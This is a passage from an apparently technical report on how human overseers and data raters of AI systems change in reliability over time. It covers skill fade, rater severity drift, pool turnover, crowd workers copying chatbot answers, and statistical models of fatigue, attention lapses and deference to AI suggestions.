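The assumption that the sources simply add up may also be wrong. Experts may get more out of a checker than novices because they can tell which of its warnings matter. In that case, a better checker could make expertise more valuable at any false-alarm rate. But if people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, the model overestimates how much they achieve together.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

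Skill in the model changes according to a simple rule:

y(t+1) = q·y(t) + u(t).

Here y(t) is human skill in period t (the unaided d′² above the baseline), q is the share of that skill kept into the next period, and u(t) is the skill gained through practice and training. Skill stays level when u = (1 − q)·y. If people with a skill of 1 lose 10% each period, they must regain 0.1 per period to stay at that level.

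Now suppose the checker fails, the organisation needs a skill of at least 1, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If people start at exactly 1 and no earlier training is about to pay off, their skill over the first four periods is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. They meet the requirement only at the start. To have 1 left in the fourth period, they must begin with

1/0.9³ = 1.372.

So the organisation needs to start with 37% more skill than the requirement. More generally, if training takes L periods, the starting skill must be the requirement divided by q^(L−1). The reserve needed is smaller if training is already under way, or if people get practice from checking by hand during the failure.

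The same rule applies to catch rates. In the model, catching 90% of errors without a checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, takes a skill of 8.31. People who start at that skill would catch only 81% by the fourth period. To still catch 90% by then, they would have to start with a skill of 11.4, which corresponds to a catch rate of 96%. A team that can only just catch 90% on the day the checker fails would therefore not stay at that level.

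The 10% loss and the four-period delay are hypothetical. An organisation could estimate its own q by repeatedly testing people without the checker, for instance on work with planted errors, and recording how much they practised between tests.

### Minimum amounts of practice

Some industries already require people to practise skills that automation would otherwise let fade. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days.

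Counting practice sessions is easier than making sure they preserve the right skill. Three landings are weak evidence that a pilot can keep track of the aircraft's position without a map, one of the weaker skills in Casner's study. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

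Pilots may also have reasons to avoid practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some don't fly by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. Overseers could easily face the same problem if their employer judged them on speed, since checking without the AI would make them look slow.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check automated work. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular tests without the AI, and anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision for a while. The minimum would depend on the catch rate the organisation needs rather than being a fixed number of hours.

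Practising without AI on live work can make the results worse. In the veterans' facilities, having AI available raised detection by about 4 percentage points, and a patient examined without it so that the doctor could practise would presumably lose that benefit. People who review text or code can mostly avoid this problem by practising on old cases with known answers. Those cases would need to include the kinds of error people would face if the checker failed, because a checker may fail precisely when the work becomes unfamiliar.

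## Changes in the pool of raters

A pool of raters can change in three ways: new people replace the old ones, the same people start applying different standards, or raters submit an AI tool's answers as their own. Each change needs a different remedy, but a team that tracks only average scores can mistake one for another, or for a change in the AI being rated.

### A worse pool in which nobody gets worse

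To find a pool's accuracy, multiply each group's share of the labels by its accuracy and add up the results:

pool accuracy = Σ (share of group g × accuracy of group g).

A pool of raters can become less accurate even if no individual rater gets worse. Suppose veterans label 95% of items correctly and newcomers label 80% correctly. When veterans supply 80% of the labels, the pool's accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. If their share falls to 30%, accuracy drops to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%, and the share of wrong labels nearly doubles, from 8% to 15.5%.

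The effect of turnover depends on how many labels the departing raters produced, rather than on how many raters leave. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna et al., 2016) analysed three large labelling projects in which the busiest fifth of workers did roughly 90% of the tasks. In such a project, losing a few of the busiest workers can change the pool a great deal.

Pool accuracy can fall even when everyone improves. If the veterans had meanwhile reached 97% and the newcomers 84%, the pool would still have dropped from 92% to 87.9%. The change splits exactly into two parts:

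change in pool accuracy = Σ (change in share × mean accuracy) + Σ (mean share × change in accuracy),

where each mean is the average of the values before and after. The first part is −7 points and comes from the new mix of people. The second is +2.9 points and comes from their improvement. A manager who saw only the total might conclude that the raters were getting careless.

### How a new reviewer hid an AI's improvement

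Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a real case. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent had conducted. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. A second joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month.

But in the batches that both reviewers scored, the newcomer's marks were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer's. By the batch of 10 August, the newcomer was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Adjusted for the reviewers, the agent's score had risen by 0.48 standard deviations since 9 May, so most of its improvement did not show in the raw average. Zhang and Esposito found that the adjusted score rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month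 over the whole period.

They could make this adjustment because the reviewers had overlapped. If two people score the same batch and neither gets harder recordings than the other, a difference between their scores can't come from a change in the agent. A single correction to all the newcomer's scores would not have been enough, because the newcomer was far stricter about delays in the agent's replies (by 1.40 standard deviations), only slightly stricter about the structure of the conversation (0.13), and less likely to report a critical failure.

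The first reviewer's scores alone show a similar improvement, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment. But the scores would also have risen if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient. The mix of job candidates also changed during the study, which could explain some of the rise.

### Rater severity in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because exam boards need marks to mean the same thing whoever gives them. They call a rater's general tendency to give low marks severity, and a change in it over time rater severity drift. Their most common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Uto (2022) explains in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. For an exam with one question and a pass-or-fail mark, and leaving out a scaling constant, it reduces to

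P(rater r passes script j) = σ(θ_j − β_r),

where θ_j is the quality of the script, β_r is the rater's severity and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A script of quality 1 has a 73% chance of passing with a rater of severity 0, and a 50% chance with a rater of severity 1.

To allow for drift, researchers replace β_r with β_rt, which gives each rater a separate severity in each period t, such as a day or a marking session. A rater's consistency may also change. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that widely used versions of the model treat both severity and consistency as unrelated to the order in which a rater sees the work.

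A model that lets severity vary would predict exactly the same marks if every script were one unit better and every rater one unit stricter. Lower marks in June than in May could therefore mean weaker scripts or stricter raters. To separate the two, raters mark some of the May scripts again in June, mixed in with the new ones. These repeated scripts are called linking items. Suppose the average mark falls from 30 to 27 out of 50, and the linking items get 2 points less than they did in May. Stricter marking then explains 2 of the 3 points, provided the raters didn't recognise the old scripts.

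A handful of linking scripts is too few to measure a shift in marking reliably. If a rater's marks for the same script typically vary by 4 points, the average change over 32 scripts has a standard error of 4 × √2 / √32 = 1 point, so even with 32 scripts a 2-point shift would only just stand out from chance.

Linking items are even more useful if experts have marked them, because researchers can then check whether the raters are right as well as whether they have changed. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research that used expert-scored responses this way to track how severely raters scored across three rounds of a multi-state American assessment.

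Studies disagree about how much raters drift. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) examined 221 teachers who marked 38,910 school-leaving essays in Slovenia over five years. A teacher's severity in one year correlated only moderately with their severity in another (0.37 to 0.55). The true correlation is probably higher, because teachers typically marked only about 100 essays a year, which makes the estimates noisy. Neither bias nor reliability showed a discernible trend as teachers gained years of marking. However, the model requires the teachers' biases to average zero, so if all of them had become stricter together, it would have attributed the lower marks to weaker essays.

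Results from other exams are less reassuring. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and concluded that individual raters were not stable, which made their marking difficult to predict from one sitting to the next. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* studied an American medical licensing exam and found that corrections for severity could lose much of their value within months. A project that measures its raters' severity once and keeps applying the same correction may therefore be using one that is out of date.

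Greater severity, like a stricter criterion, doesn't distort preference labels if it applies equally to both answers. But if a rater becomes stricter about only one quality, such as length, some of their preferences can reverse.

### Stability and drift in data labelling

The strongest evidence against drift in labelling comes from Hata and colleagues, who studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared the start and end of each worker's time on a project, including only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks.

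| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of other workers, so it would normally miss a drift that all workers shared. But the researchers also sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority decisions matched the old ones 99.3% of the time.

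The projects ran for three to nine months, but the median worker in the table worked only about 6 to 23 hours. Workers' habits changed more than their accuracy. People checking answers became about 25% faster, while those writing descriptions and questions began to repeat themselves. A few eventually submitted generic sentences that fitted almost any picture and still counted as correct.

Selection may also make the workers look steadier than they were. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned people a minimum accuracy of either 96% or 70%. Of the 267 who faced the higher standard and could see their own rating, 200 quit once they fell below it. The table compares each person with their own earlier work, so losing people who were always inaccurate wouldn't distort it, but losing people who got worse could. If 100 raters start at 90% accuracy, and half slip to 75% and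 soon quit while the rest stay at 90%, a study of only those who stayed would find no decline.

Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy also held steady under the 70% standard, which gave few people a reason to leave. Still, raters on a fixed contract can't stop when they tire of a task, so their accuracy may be less stable.

Judgements of offensiveness seem less stable than descriptions of pictures. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label the same material for hate speech on two occasions, and the labellers agreed with their own earlier labels less often than dataset builders usually assume. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring self-agreement as well as agreement between people.

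However, a rater can have low self-agreement without drifting. If a rater changes 20 labels out of 100, ten from "acceptable" to "hateful" and ten the other way, they are inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 18 of the 20 changes are to "hateful", they have probably become stricter.

The same distinction matters for feedback to an AI that is still learning. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who watched agents play simple games for five or ten minutes and rated them continuously. The same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen think standards rose during the session because people at first rewarded an agent for exploring and later expected it to reach the goal. This is plausible, but their plots group similar behaviour without showing when each rating occurred. Lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, and so could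 differences in behaviour that mattered to the person but were missed by the software's measure of similarity.

Their remedy makes sense either way. They compare only moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standard has had little time to change, and treat small differences in rating as ties. Any general strictness then cancels out, as it does in a preference label. The drawback is that the method no longer directly compares early and late behaviour.

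### Raters who use AI

Hata and colleagues collected their data before chatbots could do this kind of work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two websites in mid-2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. The 83.7% includes people who said they had used AI, and a careless participant might say so without having used it.

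A larger study found a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't written, despite measures to prevent this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a project that dismissed its worst performers would tend to keep them.

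In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of the 100 researchers with experience of hiring such workers reported seeing AI-written answers in their data. Nearly a third of those 44 said one sign was that different workers' answers were very similar.

These figures are for written answers, and the rates for preference labels could be quite different. Choosing between A and B takes one click, so asking a chatbot saves a rater less effort, unless the answers being compared are long. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Perhaps many of the suspected users had used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

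If raters use AI for labels, many of them will make the same mistakes, and adding more raters can't cancel these shared errors. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, call the AI's answers "cheap signals". These answers take little effort to get, and they tend to match even when the raters have never spoken to each other, because the raters use the same model or models with similar training.

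Suppose five raters vote on a yes-or-no label, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors. The majority is right 94% of the time. Then suppose three of them start copying a model that is 90% accurate. Average rater accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but the three copiers always outvote the other two, so the majority is right only 90% of the time. Agreement between pairs of raters rises from 68% to 81%, so anyone who measured quality by agreement would think the labels had improved.

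The danger grows quickly as more raters copy the same model. If 8% of a large pool did so, copiers would be a majority in less than 0.5% of randomly chosen panels of five, but if 83.7% did, they would be a majority in about 97%.

Copied labels are especially misleading when developers use them to evaluate a model. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a model's suggestions made their labels more like the model's. The model then looked more accurate when scored against those labels. Raters who secretly consult a similar model could inflate its measured accuracy in the same way.

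The copying is hard to detect when raters submit only a choice. Zhang and colleagues propose labelling some of the items with a popular model and checking whether the raters agree with each other more than the model's answers would predict. Prevention has had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected four of the 50 who were not asked, but a difference that small could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

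### What re-training and linking items can correct

A change in standards is an improvement if it brings the labels closer to what a careful, well-informed overseer would give. For example, a rater who used to reward a confident tone may learn to check whether the claims are true. To test whether a change is an improvement, a project can show experts the linking items on which a rater's old and new labels differ and ask which label is better, without saying which is newer.

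On matters of taste, the project team has to decide which standard to use. Ji and Chen's participants may have had good reason to expect more of an agent that had been practising, but training a reward model on their raw ratings would teach it that the same behaviour was both good and bad. Even a change to a better standard causes problems if the team treats old and new labels alike.

Re-training helps most where a group is large and inaccurate. In the earlier example, raising the newcomers' accuracy from 80% to 90% would bring the pool from 84.5% back to 91.5%, while raising the veterans' from 95% to 97% would add only 0.6 points. Waiting for the newcomers to improve on their own may not work, since Hata and colleagues found that experience made people faster but no more accurate.

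Linking items can correct for a rater's severity but not their inconsistency. Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimated that, with two raters per essay, a tenth of essays received marks that differed from their true quality by at least 5 points out of 50. Removing every rater's bias would reduce that error to 4 points, about as much as adding a third rater would.

A rater who copies from an AI may also copy on the linking items. If the AI hasn't changed since the last round, the rater will look perfectly steady on those items, even though the labels no longer reflect the rater's own judgement. A short supervised session without AI would be a better test.

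Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. This guards against changes of staff but not against a drift that all the raters share, so a project would also need to slip old items into new batches. If the whole pool leaves at once, these old items are the only link between the old and new raters. A project can use them to measure how far the two groups differ, but it needs expert answers to tell which group is right.

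## Error models in which reliability changes

Most of the changes described so far can happen inside one person, who tires, defers, stops reading or loses practice. The standard statistical model leaves no room for this. In the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, each rater has a fixed table of error rates:

P(rater i answers l when the right answer is k) = p_i(k, l).

For a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an AI's answer is faulty, the table amounts to a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, so it can distinguish a strict rater from a careless one. With ten possible labels, it has 90 free numbers per rater. Li and Yu (2014) note that the full table often overfits small datasets, and they describe two simpler versions in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. One version assumes that a rater's mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of the wrong labels, which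 leaves ten numbers. The other also assumes that the rater is equally accurate whatever the right answer is, which leaves one.

Fitting the model doesn't require known answers. The expectation–maximisation algorithm starts with the majority vote as its estimate of the right labels, estimates each rater's error rates from those labels, uses the error rates to update the labels, and repeats until little changes. It can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

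The Dawid–Skene model can't represent the order in which a worker's right and wrong labels occur. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) gives the example of two workers who each get five of ten labels right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob gets only one of his first six right and then all of the last four. The model treats them as equally reliable and gives Bob's first label as much weight as his last.

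When a rater's accuracy changes, the weight given to their votes should change too. On a yes-or-no item, if raters err independently and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is 95% accurate in the morning and 65% accurate in the afternoon should get a weight of 2.94 in the morning and 0.62 in the afternoon. A model with accuracy fixed at 80% gives a weight of 1.39 all day, which is less than half the correct morning weight and more than twice the correct afternoon weight.

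In principle, every entry in the table could change over time. But a rater gives one label at a time, which is far too little data to estimate a new table for each item. Every workable model must therefore restrict how the entries can change, and the models below differ mainly in that restriction.

### Accuracy as a curve in workload

The simplest restriction is to make accuracy a fixed function of how much work the person has done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a curve with a short warm-up followed by a decline. If n is the number of items the person has judged in the session, accuracy is

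w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n/A)² up to item A, and

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − M))) after that.

w₀ is the starting accuracy, w_peak the highest and w_base the lowest. The warm-up ends at item A, the decline is half complete at item M, and k sets how steep the decline is. In their first example, w₀ is 0.9, w_peak is 1, w_base is 0.7 and k is 0.1. A and M are 5% and 37.5% of the session length, which is items 5 and 37.5 in a session of 100. Accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 100% at item 5, then falls to 96% at item 20, 85% at item 37.5 and about 70% at item 80.

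The curve is convenient because six numbers describe a whole session, but it has the odd effect of making accuracy at a given item depend on the session's length. Since M is a fraction of that length, doubling the session to 200 items moves the midpoint to item 75. Taken literally, the same person would be 85% accurate at around item 38 of the short session and 99% accurate at the same item of the long one. People may pace themselves if they expect a long session, but probably not enough to produce that difference. Measuring A and M in items or hours seems safer.

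A more serious problem is that the curve describes only overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues spread mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, so on a yes-or-no task false alarms rise exactly as fast as catches fall. At item 37.5 the person catches 85% of errors with 15% false alarms, and at item 80 they catch 70% with 30% false alarms. Mammogram readers did the reverse and raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The remedy is to let sensitivity and the criterion each have their own curve, and then calculate

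catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is again the share of the normal distribution below a value. Keeping d′ level while c rises reproduces the earlier example of an overseer with a stricter criterion.

Under the curve, reliability also never recovers during a session and always recovers fully between sessions. The curve therefore can't represent the improvement that the Basel residents seemed to get from lunch or the decline in their late-shift reports from Monday to Friday.

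Real sessions don't all have this shape. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked at 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce one or two such drops. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the drops. Half of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

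Mou and colleagues chose three of these workers to study further. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy, which is close to guessing, between roughly the 100th and 120th picture and then returned to normal. The third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. A warm-up-and-decline curve could fit the first worker fairly well, but it can't fit the second because it never rises again after declining.

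### Hidden states of attention

A worker who stops paying attention for 20 pictures and then resumes seems to have switched between two states. Hidden Markov models represent this by assuming that the person is in one of a few states at each item, and that each state has its own table of error rates. Before the next item, there is a fixed probability of moving from one state to another. Researchers can't observe the state directly, so they infer it from the answers.

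Suppose an overseer marks answers as faulty or sound, and half of the answers are faulty. While attentive, the overseer is right 95% of the time on both kinds. While lapsed, they mark everything as sound, so they are right 50% of the time. After each item, an attentive overseer has a 2% chance of lapsing, and a lapsed one has a 5% chance of becoming attentive again. Attentive spells therefore last 50 items on average, and lapses last 20.

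If s is the probability that the overseer has lapsed, then one item later it is

s_new = 0.02 + 0.93 × s,

because 95% of lapsed overseers stay lapsed and 2% of attentive ones join them. In the long run s stops changing, which happens at 0.02/0.07, or about 29%. Long-run accuracy is then 0.71 × 95% + 0.29 × 50%, or about 82%. For an overseer who starts out attentive, average accuracy after n more items is

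82.1% + 12.9% × 0.93ⁿ.

The remaining gap shrinks by 7% with each item, so it halves about every ten items. Average accuracy is 88% after ten items and 85% after twenty. In the model, each individual's accuracy drops suddenly, at an unpredictable moment, but averaging many such drops produces a smooth curve that looks like gradual tiring.

An individual overseer's record does look different, because mistakes come in runs. Once the overseer has settled into the long-run pattern, a mistake means there is an 80% chance that they have lapsed, so the next answer is right only 61% of the time. After a correct answer, the next is right 87% of the time. If mistakes were independent, the next answer would be right 82% of the time in both cases.

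Laboratory work gives some support to the idea of states. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* found that mice's responses to what was on the screen came in runs, even after the analysis allowed for runs of difficult trials. In individual mice the effect lasted only about five trials. In *Sharing the spotlight*, researchers gave mice, monkeys and people the same virtual-reality task and sorted their behaviour into distracted, deliberate, efficient and impulsive states. All three species spent roughly the same amount of time in each. But the researchers chose in advance to divide behaviour by speed and accuracy, so the result isn't independent evidence that attention has exactly four states.

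With constant switching probabilities, the decline is nearly over after 50 items, so this model can't represent an overseer who keeps getting worse for hours. The obvious extension is to let the probabilities change. If the chance of lapsing rose from 2% to 5%, the overseer would spend half the time lapsed and long-run accuracy would drop to 72.5%. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes simulations of this kind, in which fatigue alters how people move between waiting for a signal and responding to it. Switching may also depend on recent events. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analysed 123 mice and predicted their behaviour better when the model let the chance of switching depend on their recent choices and rewards. When disengaged, the mice strongly favoured one side, which is closer to a default answer than to random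 guessing.

### Accuracy that wanders

Sometimes nobody knows why a rater is changing, and a project only wants to know how accurate they are now. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, let each rater's quality drift by small random steps:

x_t = x_(t−1) + ε_t.

The steps ε in a rater's accuracy average zero, so the model does not assume that raters tend to get better or worse. A particle filter tracks the drift by keeping a large set of guesses about the rater's current accuracy. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest evidence and less to the others, then shifts them all slightly to allow for further drift. The method also chooses which raters to ask next.

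A model in which a person's reliability changes in steps needs a value for the typical step size. According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), Donmez and colleagues assumed that this size was known and the same for everyone, an assumption that is hard to check because few datasets record when people gave each label.

A pure random walk also has no level that it tends to return to. Suppose x is measured in log-odds, so that accuracy is σ(x), and the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1. A rater who starts at 90% could easily be anywhere from 77% to 96% after 100 items, and from 55% to 98% after 400. This widening range is a reasonable way to represent our uncertainty about a rater, but an odd model of how a person's accuracy changes.

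Jung and colleagues added a pull towards a usual level:

x_t = c + φ × x_(t−1) + ε_t.

The random walk is the special case with c = 0 and φ = 1. If φ is between −1 and 1, x tends towards c/(1 − φ). (This c is unrelated to the criterion.) With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, a worker like Bob who starts at x = −1 is 27% accurate at first, 57% accurate after ten labels and 73% accurate in the long run, ignoring the random steps. A negative φ describes a worker like Alice, whose reliability alternates.

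They tested the model on dozens of crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. From each worker's first ten results, it learned to predict whether each later label would be right. For all but seven workers, its probabilities predicted this better than the worker's running accuracy, the share of labels so far that were right. When it skipped predictions close to 50:50, the share of correct predictions rose from 65% to 82%.

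Running accuracy is an easy baseline to beat, however, because it would be slow to reflect even a total collapse in reliability. After 200 labels, one more mistake lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy over the last 20 labels would have been a tougher comparison. The model also needs a record of whether past labels were right. Jung and Lease, in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, later studied how to model quality with only a few expert answers.

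Any such tracker has to choose how quickly to forget. A simple one updates its estimate after each checked item:

new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × latest result,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.03, old evidence loses half its influence in about 23 items, and the estimate for a steady 85% rater typically strays by about 4 percentage points. With β = 0.3 it takes only two items, but the estimate strays by 15 points. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) found the same trade-off in a simulation of ten labellers whose error rates swung between 0 and 50%. A setting of 0.03 tracked them well, although the estimates were least reliable when a labeller was close to guessing.

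A wandering-accuracy model can follow almost any slow change, including the slow part of a worker's recovery. But it doesn't identify the cause, so it can't show whether a rater needs a break, a refresher course or less exposure to the AI's answers. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, begin to address the cause by linking label quality to attention that changes over time, and use this to estimate how many tasks suit each worker.

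### Mistakes that follow the AI's

All of these models can let accuracy move, but a rater's mistakes still depend only on the right answer and the rater's condition. If raters can see an AI's suggestion, that is no longer true. The deference model from earlier becomes a table with one more input:

P(rater answers l when the right answer is k and the AI says m) = (1 − δ) × p(k, l), plus δ if l = m.

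In the earlier example, an overseer who deferred to the AI half the time made 90% of final decisions correctly. The overseer's accuracy was 92.5% when the AI was right and 42.5% when it was wrong, but a Dawid–Skene table would contain only the average.

The average is correct but misleading about how well raters catch each other's mistakes. If two 90% raters made independent mistakes, they would both be wrong on 1% of yes-or-no items. Two overseers like the one in the example are both wrong on 2.2%. Three-quarters of those double mistakes fall on the 5% of items where the AI is wrong, so a second rater helps least on the items an organisation would most want checked.

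Letting δ change over time, along a curve or in small random steps, would represent an overseer who comes to rely on the AI. But fitting such a model requires data that include the AI's suggestions. Mou and colleagues note that their method, which learns from a record of when the expert was right, may not fully capture biases that depend on content, such as anchoring on a number or answer the expert has already seen.

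### When the system controls the workload

In many workplaces, software decides which cases a person sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore let n grow only when the system sends an item to the person:

n_new = n + 1 if the person judges the item, and n_new = n if the AI does.

With the earlier curve, someone who has judged all of the first 80 items is about 70% accurate, while someone who has judged every fourth item, 20 in total, is 96% accurate at the same moment. A single curve based on elapsed time can't represent both people. Because a person's reliability depends partly on how many items the system sends them, a developer can't measure it once and then design the routing around it.

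The rule assumes that items handled by the AI cost the person nothing and that waiting gives no rest. Both are doubtful. Someone watching an agent work may get bored while waiting, and someone who can leave the desk may recover. A small change would allow for recovery by letting a share of the load drain away with each item:

n_new = 0.98 × n + 1 or 0.

The load then levels off at 50 for someone who receives every item, which puts accuracy at 77%, and at about 12.5 for someone who receives every fourth item, which puts it at 98%. The load equation has the same form as the skill-retention equation, but here handling more cases lowers accuracy instead of raising it. An overseer may tire from too many cases in a day or lose skill from too few over several months.

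A model of habituation needs another counter. For the security warnings, the relevant load was the number of similar warnings a person had seen, not their total workload.

Routing can also hide a change in reliability. Mou and colleagues note that a system learns how accurate a person is only from the items it sends them. If it stops sending items because the person seemed tired, it cannot detect that they have recovered.

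### Raters who get better

Reliability can also rise. People new to a labelling project misread the instructions, meet their first awkward cases and gradually work out what the project wants. Mou and colleagues represent this with a power-law practice curve, a form that psychologists have long used for skills:

p_t = p_∞ − (p_∞ − p_start) × t^(−c).

With their values of 65% for starting accuracy, 100% for final accuracy and 0.8 for c, accuracy is 80% on the second item, 90% on the fifth and 94% on the tenth. They chose these values for a very short test sequence, and real raters would presumably improve more slowly.

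Even when raters improve, the change can mislead a method that assumes their behaviour is constant. Suppose new raters choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time because they mistake length for thoroughness. After 100 labels they learn better and choose it only 40% of the time. Over 300 labels, they have chosen the longer answer 53% of the time. A reward model that treats all the labels alike would learn a slight preference for long answers, although the raters came to prefer shorter ones.

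*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studied software that infers what someone wants from their behaviour. Simulated demonstrators learned by trial and error to move around a small grid with two rewards and a hole. The observer had to identify the demonstrator's goal from 25 possibilities, so it initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed constant behaviour had barely raised that probability, because it treated the beginner's mistakes as evidence of what the beginner wanted. Inference was similarly impaired when the observer assumed that an experienced demonstrator was still learning.

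An observer that modeled the demonstrator as learning did much better, even when it was somewhat wrong about how the demonstrator learned. In one set of runs, the true value of one parameter in the learning rule was 0.5, and observers that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true goal a probability of at least 20%. A rough model of how the demonstrator changes may therefore be far better than a model that assumes no change.

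A learner sometimes revealed more than an expert would have. For example, if two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, an expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so pressing either one reveals nothing about their tastes. A learner who presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again shows that they like apples.

These demonstrators were simple programs with known learning rules, so the results don't show how well the approach would work with people. The results also don't transfer easily to fatigue, because a learner's changes in behaviour help show what they are aiming for, while a tired rater's changes mostly reflect a wish to stop working. They do support the common precaution of letting people practise before collecting data, because the observer's inferences were worst for the earliest demonstrations.

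### Four explanations for one accuracy curve

Several error models fit the earlier example of an overseer whose average accuracy falls from 95% to 82%, with half of the decline in the first ten items. Lapses of attention produce that curve, but so would a gradual loss of sensitivity or a gradually rising criterion, if either changed at the right speed. Growing deference would also produce it if a second AI suggested a mark for each answer and was right 70% of the time, and the overseer went from ignoring it to deferring on about 51% of items.

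The four overseers have the same accuracy at every point in the session but behave quite differently by the end. The table assumes that faulty and sound answers come in random order and that the second AI is equally accurate on both.

| What has changed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy just after a mistake | Accuracy when the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | 82% | 18% | 82% | 82% |
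| Stricter criterion | 64% | 0.2% | 82% | 82% |
| Lapses of attention | 68% | 4% | 61% | 82% |
| Deference to the AI | 82% | 18% | 82% | 46% |

The stricter criterion can be identified from false alarms, lapses from runs of mistakes, and deference from errors that match the AI's. An organisation that recorded only accuracy would have none of this evidence. The differences are large enough to find in a few hundred items. Among 200 late-session items, about 36 would be mistakes. The share of right answers just after a mistake would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points, while the gap on this measure between lapses and the other explanations is 21 points. Real overseers may be doing several of these things at once, and separating them would take more data.

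A break can help distinguish temporary causes from lost skill, provided someone checks the first few items afterward. An overseer who returned fully attentive and followed the same curve would average 92% on the first ten items but only 84% on the first hundred, so a test that averaged over all hundred could easily miss the recovery. To find out whether workload matters apart from time, a manager could give one group half as many items over the same hours and compare the two groups at the end.

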